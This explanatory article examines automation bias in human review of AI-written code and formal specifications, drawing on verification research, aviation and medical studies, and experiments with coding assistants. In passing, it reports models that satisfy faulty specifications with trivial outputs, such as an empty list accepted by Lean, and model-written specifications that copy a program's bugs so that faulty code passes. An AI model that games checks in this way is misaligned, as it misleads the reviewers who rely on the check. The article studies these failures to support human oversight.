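# Automation bias when people review code and formal specifications written by AI

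## What reviewers of machine-written code and specifications have to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept or follow a machine's output instead of checking it. Psychologists have long studied it in people who work with automated aids, and it now matters in software too, where people are still supposed to check code written by AI. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that language models produce code faster than people can review it. If reviewers also read that code less critically than they would read a colleague's, they will miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

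Code review is the usual form of checking. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which lists the lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it, asks questions, and approves or rejects it before it becomes part of the program. They have to work out what the change is for and whether the code does that, including on inputs the author never thought about. Automated tests help, but each test tries only one input. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, make the standard point that tests can typically show that a program has bugs, but not that it has none.

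### Why a proof changes what people have to read

A formal specification is a statement, in a logical or programming language, of what a system must do. For a single function, it usually consists of preconditions (what must be true of the inputs) and postconditions (what must be true of the result). A verifier is a program that checks whether code satisfies such a specification. A successful check covers every permitted input, which ordinary tests cannot do.

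Suppose a verifier accepts a two-thousand-line program against a twenty-line specification. A reviewer who trusts the verifier doesn't have to read the program to find out whether it meets the specification, but still has to decide whether the specification describes what people wanted, which the verifier can't check. Dai and colleagues put this formally. Let I be the set of input-output pairs that the user intends, and S the set that the specification admits. The specification is sound if S ⊆ I (it admits nothing unintended), complete if I ⊆ S (it admits everything intended), and correct if it is both. Software can often compare one formula with another, but it can't compare S with I, because only the user knows I.

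When code comes with a proof, people have much less to read, but each line matters more, because a mistake in the specification lets through every program that exploits it, each with a valid proof. Proofs are also getting easier to produce. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave formal specifications to off-the-shelf language models, which produced code with an accepted proof for 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, three languages with verifiers.

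A misformalization is a formal statement that is well formed but does not mean what its author intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the English requirement is to remove the first element of an array `a`, but the formal version equates the result with `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which removes the last element instead. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written in Lean, catalogues similarly small errors: missing brackets, wrong quantifiers and omitted hypotheses.

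### Two faulty specifications that a verifier accepts

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in increasing order, meaning that for any two positions i < j, the item at i is no greater than the item at j. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. The verifier will prove that the program meets the specification on every input. Amster and colleagues use this case to explain what verification leaves out. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, the same number of times. Without this condition, the specification is complete but unsound in the terms above, since it admits every correct answer and a great many wrong ones. Specialists know to ask for both conditions. *VerifyThis 2019* (2020), the report on a program-verification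 contest, sets "sorted" and "a permutation of the input" as separate things to prove.

The textbook case has a real counterpart that is harder to catch. Bursuc and colleagues gave a model a Lean task whose specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. The model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. The specification requires that, for every x, x is in the result *if and only if* x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. For an empty result, both sides are false for every x, because x is not in the result and occurs zero times, so the equivalence holds. The author had put the "exactly once" condition inside the equivalence when it belonged outside. A reviewer who knew the empty-list trick and looked for a clause about the input's items would have found one. The file contained an example with the expected output, but as a comment,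 which Lean ignores.

The other example concerns behaviour over time. Engineers often state such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic and evaluates formulas over an endless sequence of moments. The rule in English is "whenever the alarm sounds, the valve is eventually closed". The correct formula is

always (alarm → eventually closed),

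which has the standard form of a "response" property, where *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) has every trigger eventually followed by its response. Suppose that the author writes this:

eventually (alarm → closed).

The faulty formula, "eventually (alarm → closed)", has most of the same words. But an implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a single moment without an alarm satisfies the formula. It holds, for example, in a run where the alarm is silent for the first second and then sounds forever while the valve stays open. The only runs that violate it are those in which the alarm is sounding and the valve is open at every moment. A model checker (a verifier that examines all possible runs of a model) will therefore accept any valve controller, even one that never closes the valve, provided that every run has a moment without an alarm. The tool checks the property as written,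 and Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) write in *Little Tricky Logic* that "there are no safeguards" for users who misunderstand their own property.

That is a little too strong for the alarm rule, because some model checkers also look for vacuity, meaning that a property passes although part of it made no difference to the result. The alarm formula would still pass if "closed" were replaced by "false", so a vacuity check can raise a warning. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) cites an earlier finding that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the check is now standard in commercial model checkers but has no equivalent for the hand-written checks and test suites used to decide whether to accept the work of AI agents.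 A vacuity check would also miss the gap in the sorting specification when the program really does sort, because the ordering condition then affects the result and the check cannot test a condition that nobody wrote down.

### Who reads the specification when an AI wrote it

Some plans for AI safety depend on people doing this reading well. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They expect that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, and that people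 need to understand only that code. People may still have to audit the other two components. The proposal ranks approaches to each component by rigour. One level for world models uses causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited, and one level for safety specifications uses parts that an AI system synthesised and people audited. At those levels, the guarantee depends on how well people do the audits.

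*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea, for small programs, of how often such an auditor would face a bad specification. The study gave three language models 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 faulty. Each program came with its English requirement but no indication of whether it was faulty. The models had to write a formal specification for each program, and a verifier called Frama-C then checked the program against it. A faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful to the requirement.

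| Model | Correct programs that passed (of 500) | Faulty programs that passed (of 903) | Faulty passes where the specification followed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 27 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 36 |

A correct program was only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a faulty one for GPT-5.4-mini, and about seven times as likely for GPT-5.5. Failing was also weak evidence of a fault, since most correct programs failed too. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a specification that was valid and, by the study's classification, faithful to the requirement.

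The last column matters most for a reviewer. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications that let faulty programs through into weak ones, which were too loose to expose the bug, and misled ones, which had copied the program's wrong behaviour. For all three models, most were misled. Someone who checks a misled specification against the code will find that they agree, and can find the error only by going back to the English requirement. The study has limits. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, and contest problems are shorter and clearer than industrial requirements. The automatic classification of specifications as weak or misled agreed only moderately with human judgement, though the counts of passes don't depend on it. No human reviewer took part, so the study measures the errors reviewers would face but not which ones they would miss.

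Having another model do the review helps only partly. Asking the same model many times and taking the most common answer can fail because its errors are correlated. Dai and colleagues sampled thirty specifications for a small task, which was to find the last position in a list where the value drops, or return −1 if it never does. Only five were correct, and eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when there was a drop, so a vote would have picked the mistake.

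Amster and colleagues tested a model as a judge of whether a formal statement matches a requirement. Shown both together, it scored between 79.6 and 84.0, depending on the language. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs it accepted and the percentage of defective pairs it rejected. The researchers suspected that a model that has just read "sort a list" is more likely to read the formal statement as a specification of sorting. So they had one model translate the formal statement into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the two English texts, which raised the score by 8.2 to 9.8 points. Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, so this bias did some harm, but not much. Human readers may have the same weakness, but these results are about models.

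### Automation bias and its possible causes

Automation researchers distinguish two kinds of error that come from relying on a machine. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a reviewer skips a function on which an AI review tool left no comment. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine proposed it, such as accepting a faulty fix. A related term, complacency, means reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right. Formal verification can lead to omission errors even when the verifier's result is correct, as in the sorting example, because reviewers may take "the program meets its specification" to mean "the program does what we wanted".

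Suppose an AI system wrote the faulty alarm rule and a reviewer approved it. She could have missed the error because of a label effect, a fluency effect or a workload effect. A label effect is a change in review caused by being told that an AI is the author. She may have known that an AI wrote the rule and read it differently as a result. A fluency effect is a change caused by the polished, plausible form of the text, whoever the reader thinks wrote it. The formula came with a neat comment giving the intended rule in English, and she may have read the comment and assumed that the formula matched. A workload effect is a change caused by the number, size or repetition of the items under review. The rule may have been the ninetieth of two hundred that afternoon, and she may have been worn down by then.

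Only the label effect depends on the reviewer's beliefs about the author. Reviewers would have treated the same smooth prose, or the same two hundred rules, the same way if a human colleague had written them. AI authorship can still affect review through fluency and workload, because AI systems produce polished text in large amounts.

The label effect could also go in either direction, since a reviewer might trust an AI more or less than a colleague. That makes simple counts of caught errors hard to interpret. Reviewers who distrust AI may reject more of everything, so they catch more flawed items but also reject more sound ones. Their response criterion (how much suspicion they need before rejecting an item) has then shifted, but their sensitivity (how well they tell flawed items from sound ones) may not have changed.

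People often cite studies of one effect as evidence about another. In a hypothetical experiment, two groups review the same twenty functions, some with planted bugs. One group is told that a colleague wrote them and the other that an AI did, and both find the same bugs and raise the same false alarms. That is decent evidence against a label effect, at least for those reviewers and functions. It is no evidence about fluency or workload, because neither the text nor the amount of it differed between the groups.

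Suppose a company adopts a coding assistant, its pull requests double, reviewers spend half as long on each, and more bugs get through. This would not prove that people over-trust AI, because the reviewers might have behaved the same way if the company had doubled its number of programmers. The code may also have contained bugs that are harder to spot, which is separate from the three effects. Different causes also need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity might remove a label effect, but it would not help reviewers who have twice as much to read.

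## What research on automation says about human vigilance

Psychologists measured how well people check machines long before machines wrote software. Many early experiments put volunteers in simulated cockpits, where an experimenter can make an automated aid fail at a chosen moment and count who notices. These experiments show that people using an aid miss problems that they catch without one. But the size of the effect varies a lot with the task and the people, and a cockpit aid differs from an AI author in ways that matter for code review.

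### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. When the routine missed one, they had to catch it themselves. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

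The experiments compared steady with changing reliability, and people monitored worse when reliability was steady, even though some of them had a routine that was steadily poor. Perhaps people remember to check a machine when its quality keeps changing. Complacency also appeared only when people had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. A programmer who reviews an AI's pull request between two pieces of her own work is in roughly the busy pilot's position, while a full-time auditor may not be.

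### Missing what the aid misses, and following it when it is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues separated omission errors from commission errors in experiments published in 1999 and 2000. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one of these experiments, in which 80 undergraduates flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their plane passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. This group was told that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

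Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups had the same gauges. Commission errors were even more common, with students following an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

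Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it, because the aid helped on the 88 ordinary events. Reporting only overall accuracy can therefore hide automation bias, and reporting only the planted errors can make a useful aid look harmful. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

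Having a second person share the monitoring did not produce a statistically significant reduction in errors in Skitka's experiment with 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. The co-pilot in each pair also did multiplication problems. Instructing people that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining omission and commission errors in advance reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 under ordinary instructions, but had no effect on omission errors.

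A null result from 96 crews can't rule out a modest benefit from a partner, especially one busy with arithmetic. But it is evidence against assuming that two approvals on a pull request give twice the protection of one. It also suggests that a standing warning that AI output may contain mistakes won't help much by itself.

Accountability looks more promising. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Software teams already have some of this accountability, since the approver's name usually stays attached to the change. The cockpit studies can't show whether it is as effective when the approver can say "the AI wrote it".

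### Attention and trust

People sometimes follow an aid they know to be fallible even when a better source of information is on the same screen. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Because the machine is usually right, reduced monitoring rarely has visible consequences, so the habit grows stronger. They argued that automation bias can occur even when a person looks at the right instrument, because they may not properly take in what it shows. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove them.

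On this account, a reviewer doesn't have to believe that the AI is excellent in order to over-rely on it. She may only have learned, over a few hundred uneventful approvals, that close reading seldom turns anything up. (Whether programmers do become habituated to coding agents in this way is something that project records can show better than a flight simulator.)

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as a behaviour. People misuse automation when they rely on it too much and disuse it when they rely on it too little. The aim is reliance that fits what the automation can do. The paper breaks this fit into several properties. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Resolution is how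 finely trust tracks differences in capability; when it is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust distinguishes one function of the machine from another.

Suppose a coding assistant writes excellent input forms and poor concurrent code (code in which several processes run at once and can interfere with each other). A reviewer whose trust matches the assistant's average quality is well calibrated overall, but if she gives every file the same scrutiny, she will waste time on the forms and miss errors in the concurrent code. She needs trust that varies with the kind of code (functional specificity), and a general warning to trust AI less wouldn't give her that.

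Lee and See also stress that trust doesn't fully determine reliance, because workload, self-confidence and the effort involved matter too. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. The reverse seems just as likely in code review, where a reviewer who distrusts the AI approves its work because forty other changes are waiting. Approval rates alone therefore can't show how much reviewers trust the AI.

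### Experts with AI advice

Cockpit experiments with students leave open whether trained professionals behave the same way with modern AI. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathologists, pathology residents and other pathology staff. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers used a real model, which made its own errors on unfamiliar images. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for molecular testing.

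The AI made the experts more accurate on average. But in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer that matched the AI's error, which Rosbach and colleagues call a 7% rate of automation bias. In another 29, experts corrected a wrong answer when they had the AI. The harmful reversals were equally common with and without a countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates each, but their average error grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under time pressure. There were too few cases for a proper statistical test, and a countdown on each image is a poor imitation of a pile of waiting slides, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge.

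The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many where the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. On the other hand, pathologists disagree a good deal about tumour percentages, and some would presumably have crossed the 25% line on a second look without any AI, but the experiment had no second unaided round to measure this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same data, found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and had more influence under time pressure. More experienced staff relied on it less.

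Other medical experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The lower figures cover only cases where the advice was wrong, which is one reason they are so much worse than Rosbach's 7%. The gap between the figures also combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, separated the two by measuring accuracy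 before and after the advice. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of medical studies in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a risk of 20% would become about 25%. The estimate comes from a small body of research that mostly predates current AI.

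Surveys of the wider literature are more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. When experts did a task like their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent, which makes the radiologists look like an exception. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and US military cadets at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

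There is decent evidence that wrong advice from a machine misleads some people, including professionals, but there is no general rate that would apply to code review.

### Polished text and plausible faults

In the mammogram experiment, the machine's advice was a category, but an AI that writes code produces a long, tidy text, and the tidiness may itself affect the reader. Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easily people take in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often.

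Some findings on fluency have held up better than others. The best-supported is that people rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which many laboratories have reproduced. The evidence that legibility alone has the same effect is weaker. A related claim, that hard-to-read print makes people reason more carefully, has held up poorly. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the best-known experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on the share of problems solved. This gives little reason to expect that making AI code harder to read would make reviewers more careful.

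These experiments also differ from code review, because people judging whether a town is in Chile usually can't work out the answer and fall back on whatever cue they have, whereas a reviewer can work through the code. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent AI text makes automation bias worse, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* supports the concern by pointing out that generative AI explains its recommendations, and that a coherent explanation may make them seem more credible even when the reasoning is weak.

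Polish might also mislead sensible reviewers. When a person writes code, clear names and careful comments are probably some evidence of careful thought, because the person who wrote them also worked out the code. A language model can write careful comments whether or not the code works. Reviewers who learned to treat polish as a sign of care would then be applying a sound rule where it no longer holds.

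In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that faults in AI code are harder to see than faults in human code. He reasons that a programmer working alone on unfamiliar code has to understand it before she can change it, so if she doesn't understand it, she can't finish. When an AI makes the change and the automated tests pass, nothing forces her to understand it, and she has to judge her own understanding, which people do poorly. He cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", the finding that people think they understand devices such as sewing machines much better than they do. He also argues that human programmers go wrong in many ways, through slips, overload or a misread requirement, and a reviewer who thinks differently has a fair chance of noticing. A language model generates probable continuations, so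 its faulty code tends to look like correct code.

Spinellis argues this without new data. The first step seems right about programmers who used to write code and now approve it. It applies less well to reviewers of a colleague's pull request, who never had to understand the code to approve it. The last step is less certain, because human bugs that survive compilation, tests and the author's own reading also tend to look plausible, since the implausible ones get caught earlier. Testing the claim would require comparing AI and human bugs that had passed the same checks.

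### Telling suspicion apart from discernment

Signal detection theory quantifies the difference between a shift in a reviewer's response criterion and a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer reads formal specifications, some of them flawed. Each one arouses some suspicion in her, and she rejects it if the suspicion exceeds a threshold, her response criterion. Her suspicion of sound specifications follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For flawed ones, the mean is higher by d′, which measures her sensitivity. If d′ is 0, flawed and sound specifications look the same to her.

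Suppose d′ is 1, so suspicion averages 0 for sound items and 1 for flawed ones. With the neutral criterion, the reviewer rejects any item whose suspicion is above 0.5, halfway between the two means. She catches 69% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 31% of sound ones. If she becomes more lenient by half a standard deviation, moving the threshold to 1.0, she catches 50% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 16% of sound ones.

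Finally, suppose she keeps her original threshold of 0.5, but the flaws become harder to see, so d′ falls to 0.5. She again catches 50% of the flaws but still rejects 31% of the sound items.

| Reviewer | Flaws caught (of 20) | Sound items rejected (of 80) | Flawed share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, threshold 0.5 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 10.0% |
| d′ = 1, threshold 1.0 (more lenient) | 10 | 12.7 | 12.9% |
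| d′ = 0.5, threshold 0.5 (less sensitive) | 10 | 24.7 | 15.3% |

A study that reports only the hit rate, the share of flaws caught, doesn't show whether a reviewer is lenient or less sensitive. Researchers can calculate sensitivity if they also have the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items wrongly rejected. The formula is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into its position on the standard normal curve. For the lenient reviewer this gives 0 − (−1) = 1, so her sensitivity hasn't changed.

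If Spinellis is right that AI faults look more like correct code, d′ is lower for AI code. If polish makes every item, sound or flawed, look half a standard deviation less suspicious, the result is the same as in the lenient row. Affirmation bias, a tendency to answer "valid" whether or not the item is valid, would also show up as leniency.

A lenient criterion can be reasonable. If the reviewer only wanted to make as few wrong decisions as possible, her best threshold would be d′/2 + ln(80/20)/d′, or about 1.9. She would then catch only about four of the 20 flaws and wrongly reject about two sound items. That is roughly 19 errors in total, compared with about 31 under the neutral criterion and 20 if she approved everything without reading it. But this count treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Approving a flawed specification is usually worse, because it can do far more damage than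 the hour or two of work lost when a sound one is rejected.

### When flaws are rare

The formula also implies that an error-minimising reviewer will want more evidence before rejecting anything when flaws are rarer. People do something similar without calculating it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues attributed this "prevalence effect" mostly to a shift in criterion, with little loss of sensitivity.

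If the effect carries over to code review, reviewers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as AI systems improve. Fewer errors per item would still get through, because there would be fewer to miss. Out of 1,000 images, the volunteers in the first condition would miss 35 tools (7% of 500) and those in the second would miss three (30% of 10). The total number of missed errors would also fall, unless the amount of code grew faster than the number missed per item fell. But review would be a weaker separate safeguard, which matters most if the few remaining errors are serious.

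Searching for the shape of a tool also differs from reasoning about a formula. Searchers can give up too early on an image, and reviewers may skim in much the same way, but these experiments can't establish that they do.

### Where the cockpit comparison is weak

A cockpit aid gives advice on a task that the pilot could do without it, using the gauges. An AI author produces the thing under review, and the reviewer may have no equivalent of the gauges to check it against. In Skitka's experiment, students could check the aid by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate. To check whether a specification is faithful, a reviewer has to go back to the English requirement, which may be vague, and reason about cases that nobody wrote down. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which studies language models that use security tools, cites research on human decision-making in which explanations increased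 over-reliance but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking a specification often isn't easy in that sense.

Reviewers could be better or worse at catching errors than the participants in these studies. They know that finding faults is their job, while the students were mainly trying to fly, and Parasuraman's participants monitored very well when monitoring was their only task. But those participants were looking for malfunctions on a display, and a reviewer who gives a specification her full attention can still fail to think of the missing condition. Commission errors are also harder to define in code review, because approving an AI's faulty code looks just like approving a colleague's, whereas following an aid's wrong instruction is a distinct act. To attribute the error to automation bias, one needs to know whether the same reviewer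 would have approved the same code from a human.

The comparison works much better for the tools around the code, such as AI review tools, test suites and verifiers. Like the cockpit aid, they give a signal next to evidence that the reviewer could inspect herself, so the automation experiments give fairly direct reason to expect omission errors when reviewers use these tools.

Research on automation also suggests a remedy, though it would need some adapting. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A reviewer can't judge a specification before she sees it, but she can first write down what it should require, with a few example inputs and acceptable outputs. For a sorting function, she might list the input 3, 1, 2 with the output 1, 2, 3. She could then check whether the specification would also allow an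 empty list as the output for that input.

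## Experiments on people who write code with an AI assistant

The claim that AI makes programmers both careless and overconfident is based in large part on an experiment from 2022. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) reported that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Most similar experiments didn't find that ordinary assistants made code clearly less secure, and the evidence on overconfidence is mixed. All of these experiments were about writing code, so they provide limited evidence about code review.

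### The 2022 experiment

Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people, mostly students at two US universities, and kept 47 after the others failed a screening question or quit. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates, and 15% were professionals. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex, an early language model for code, while the other 14 worked without one. Participants with the assistant typed requests into a separate panel and could copy the output into their own program. Both groups could search the web.

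Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks, which the researchers introduced as "security-related programming problems". The tasks were to encrypt and decrypt a string, sign a message with a cryptographic key, open files only from a permitted directory, add a record to a database, turn a number into text with commas, and display a user's text in a browser. Perry and colleagues left the browser task out of the analysis because its wording was too vague and many people had just sent the text to a pop-up or a log.

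Two of the researchers graded the answers, using separate criteria for each task. The answers missing from the table below were either partly secure or impossible to judge, for example because they didn't run.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
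| Restrict file access (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a database record (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

The file task shows how code can work and still be insecure. The assistant often produced a function that checked whether the path started with "/safedir", the permitted directory. The path "/safedir/../private" passes that check, but ".." means "go up one level", so it leads outside the directory. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then for a version that refused files outside "/safedir", and submitted the result, which used this kind of check. The function would have passed any test with ordinary paths. Most people who solved the task securely already knew that the program must first work out where a path leads, or learned this on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant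 may have searched the web less. If so, their code was less secure partly because they read less about the problem.

The assistant group had fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks. Perry and colleagues call the difference significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a secure answer while holding the others constant, and controlled for whether participants had taken a security class, whether they were students and how long they had been programming. Across all five tasks, the assistant multiplied the odds of a secure answer by about 0.53, with a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a very large harm to none. In the regressions for single tasks, the assistant's effect came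 closest to significance on encryption (p = 0.018), but missed the threshold of 0.01 set by the correction for multiple tests.

Simpler comparisons between the groups did give significant results on several tasks, but some of these are fragile. On the signing task, one of 33 people with the assistant and three of 14 without it wrote a secure answer. Perry and colleagues got a p-value of 0.039 from a chi-squared test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07. On the database task, they report in their text that 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, but their table gives 21%. Their p-value of 0.041 fits the 7% figure, and with 21% it would be about 0.3.

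The assistant probably did harm with that model and those tasks. The difference went the same way on four tasks, and the researchers' review of the screen recordings linked most of the security mistakes in the assistant group to the assistant. But 14 people are too few for a good estimate of how much harm it did.

### What the participants believed about their code

Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" for each task. On all five tasks, the average rating was higher in the assistant group. Perry and colleagues give no significance test for these averages, and some of the more striking comparisons depend on very few people. For instance, among participants who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the control group had only two such participants.

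Participants with the assistant also rated how much they trusted it to produce secure code, and those whose answers were secure trusted it less. On the file task, trust averaged 1.5 among people with secure answers and 4.0 among people with insecure ones. On the signing task, the averages were 1.0 and 3.53, but the 1.0 appears to be a single person's answer.

People who wrote safer code also put more work into their requests and the output. Perry and colleagues compared each submitted answer with the closest output from the assistant and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed significant edits. Participants could also change the model's temperature, which controls how varied its output is. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it wrote insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who didn't. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of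 the assistant's outputs, while those with it copied 6.7%.

Distrust and effort may protect people from bad suggestions, but a more skilled programmer would also trust the assistant less, edit more and write safer code, even if the distrust itself made no difference. Perry and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the temperature setting, since people who are comfortable with programming tools may both explore the settings and write better code. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to edit more or trust less.

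### Other early experiments

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had already run a similar experiment with a different result. They asked computing students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which small mistakes with memory are common and often exploitable. The students had two weeks and worked on their own computers, and half of them received suggestions from an earlier Codex model, which Perry and colleagues describe as less powerful. Students with the assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without it. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs began in code the students had written themselves and 36% in suggestions they had accepted. Only 58 of the 105 people who signed up submitted code that could be analysed. If the assistant influenced who dropped out, the groups were no longer quite comparable.

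Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, studied 25 students and professionals who wrote C with or without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot made little difference to the security of the code on the easier of two problems, but on the harder one, code written with Copilot tended to be more secure. The researchers suspect that people who struggle with a hard problem stop thinking about security, so another source of code may help them.

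Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, gave professional developers a poisoned tool, one that an attacker has tampered with so that it suggests insecure code. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 professionals took part in the lab experiment, and that those with the poisoned tool were more likely to write insecure code. So professionals adopt bad suggestions too, at least some of the time. But the experiment can't show how often an ordinary assistant makes bad suggestions.

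These experiments all date from the first two years of AI coding assistants. They are useful as history, but the models they used are long out of date.

### Newer experiments with professional developers

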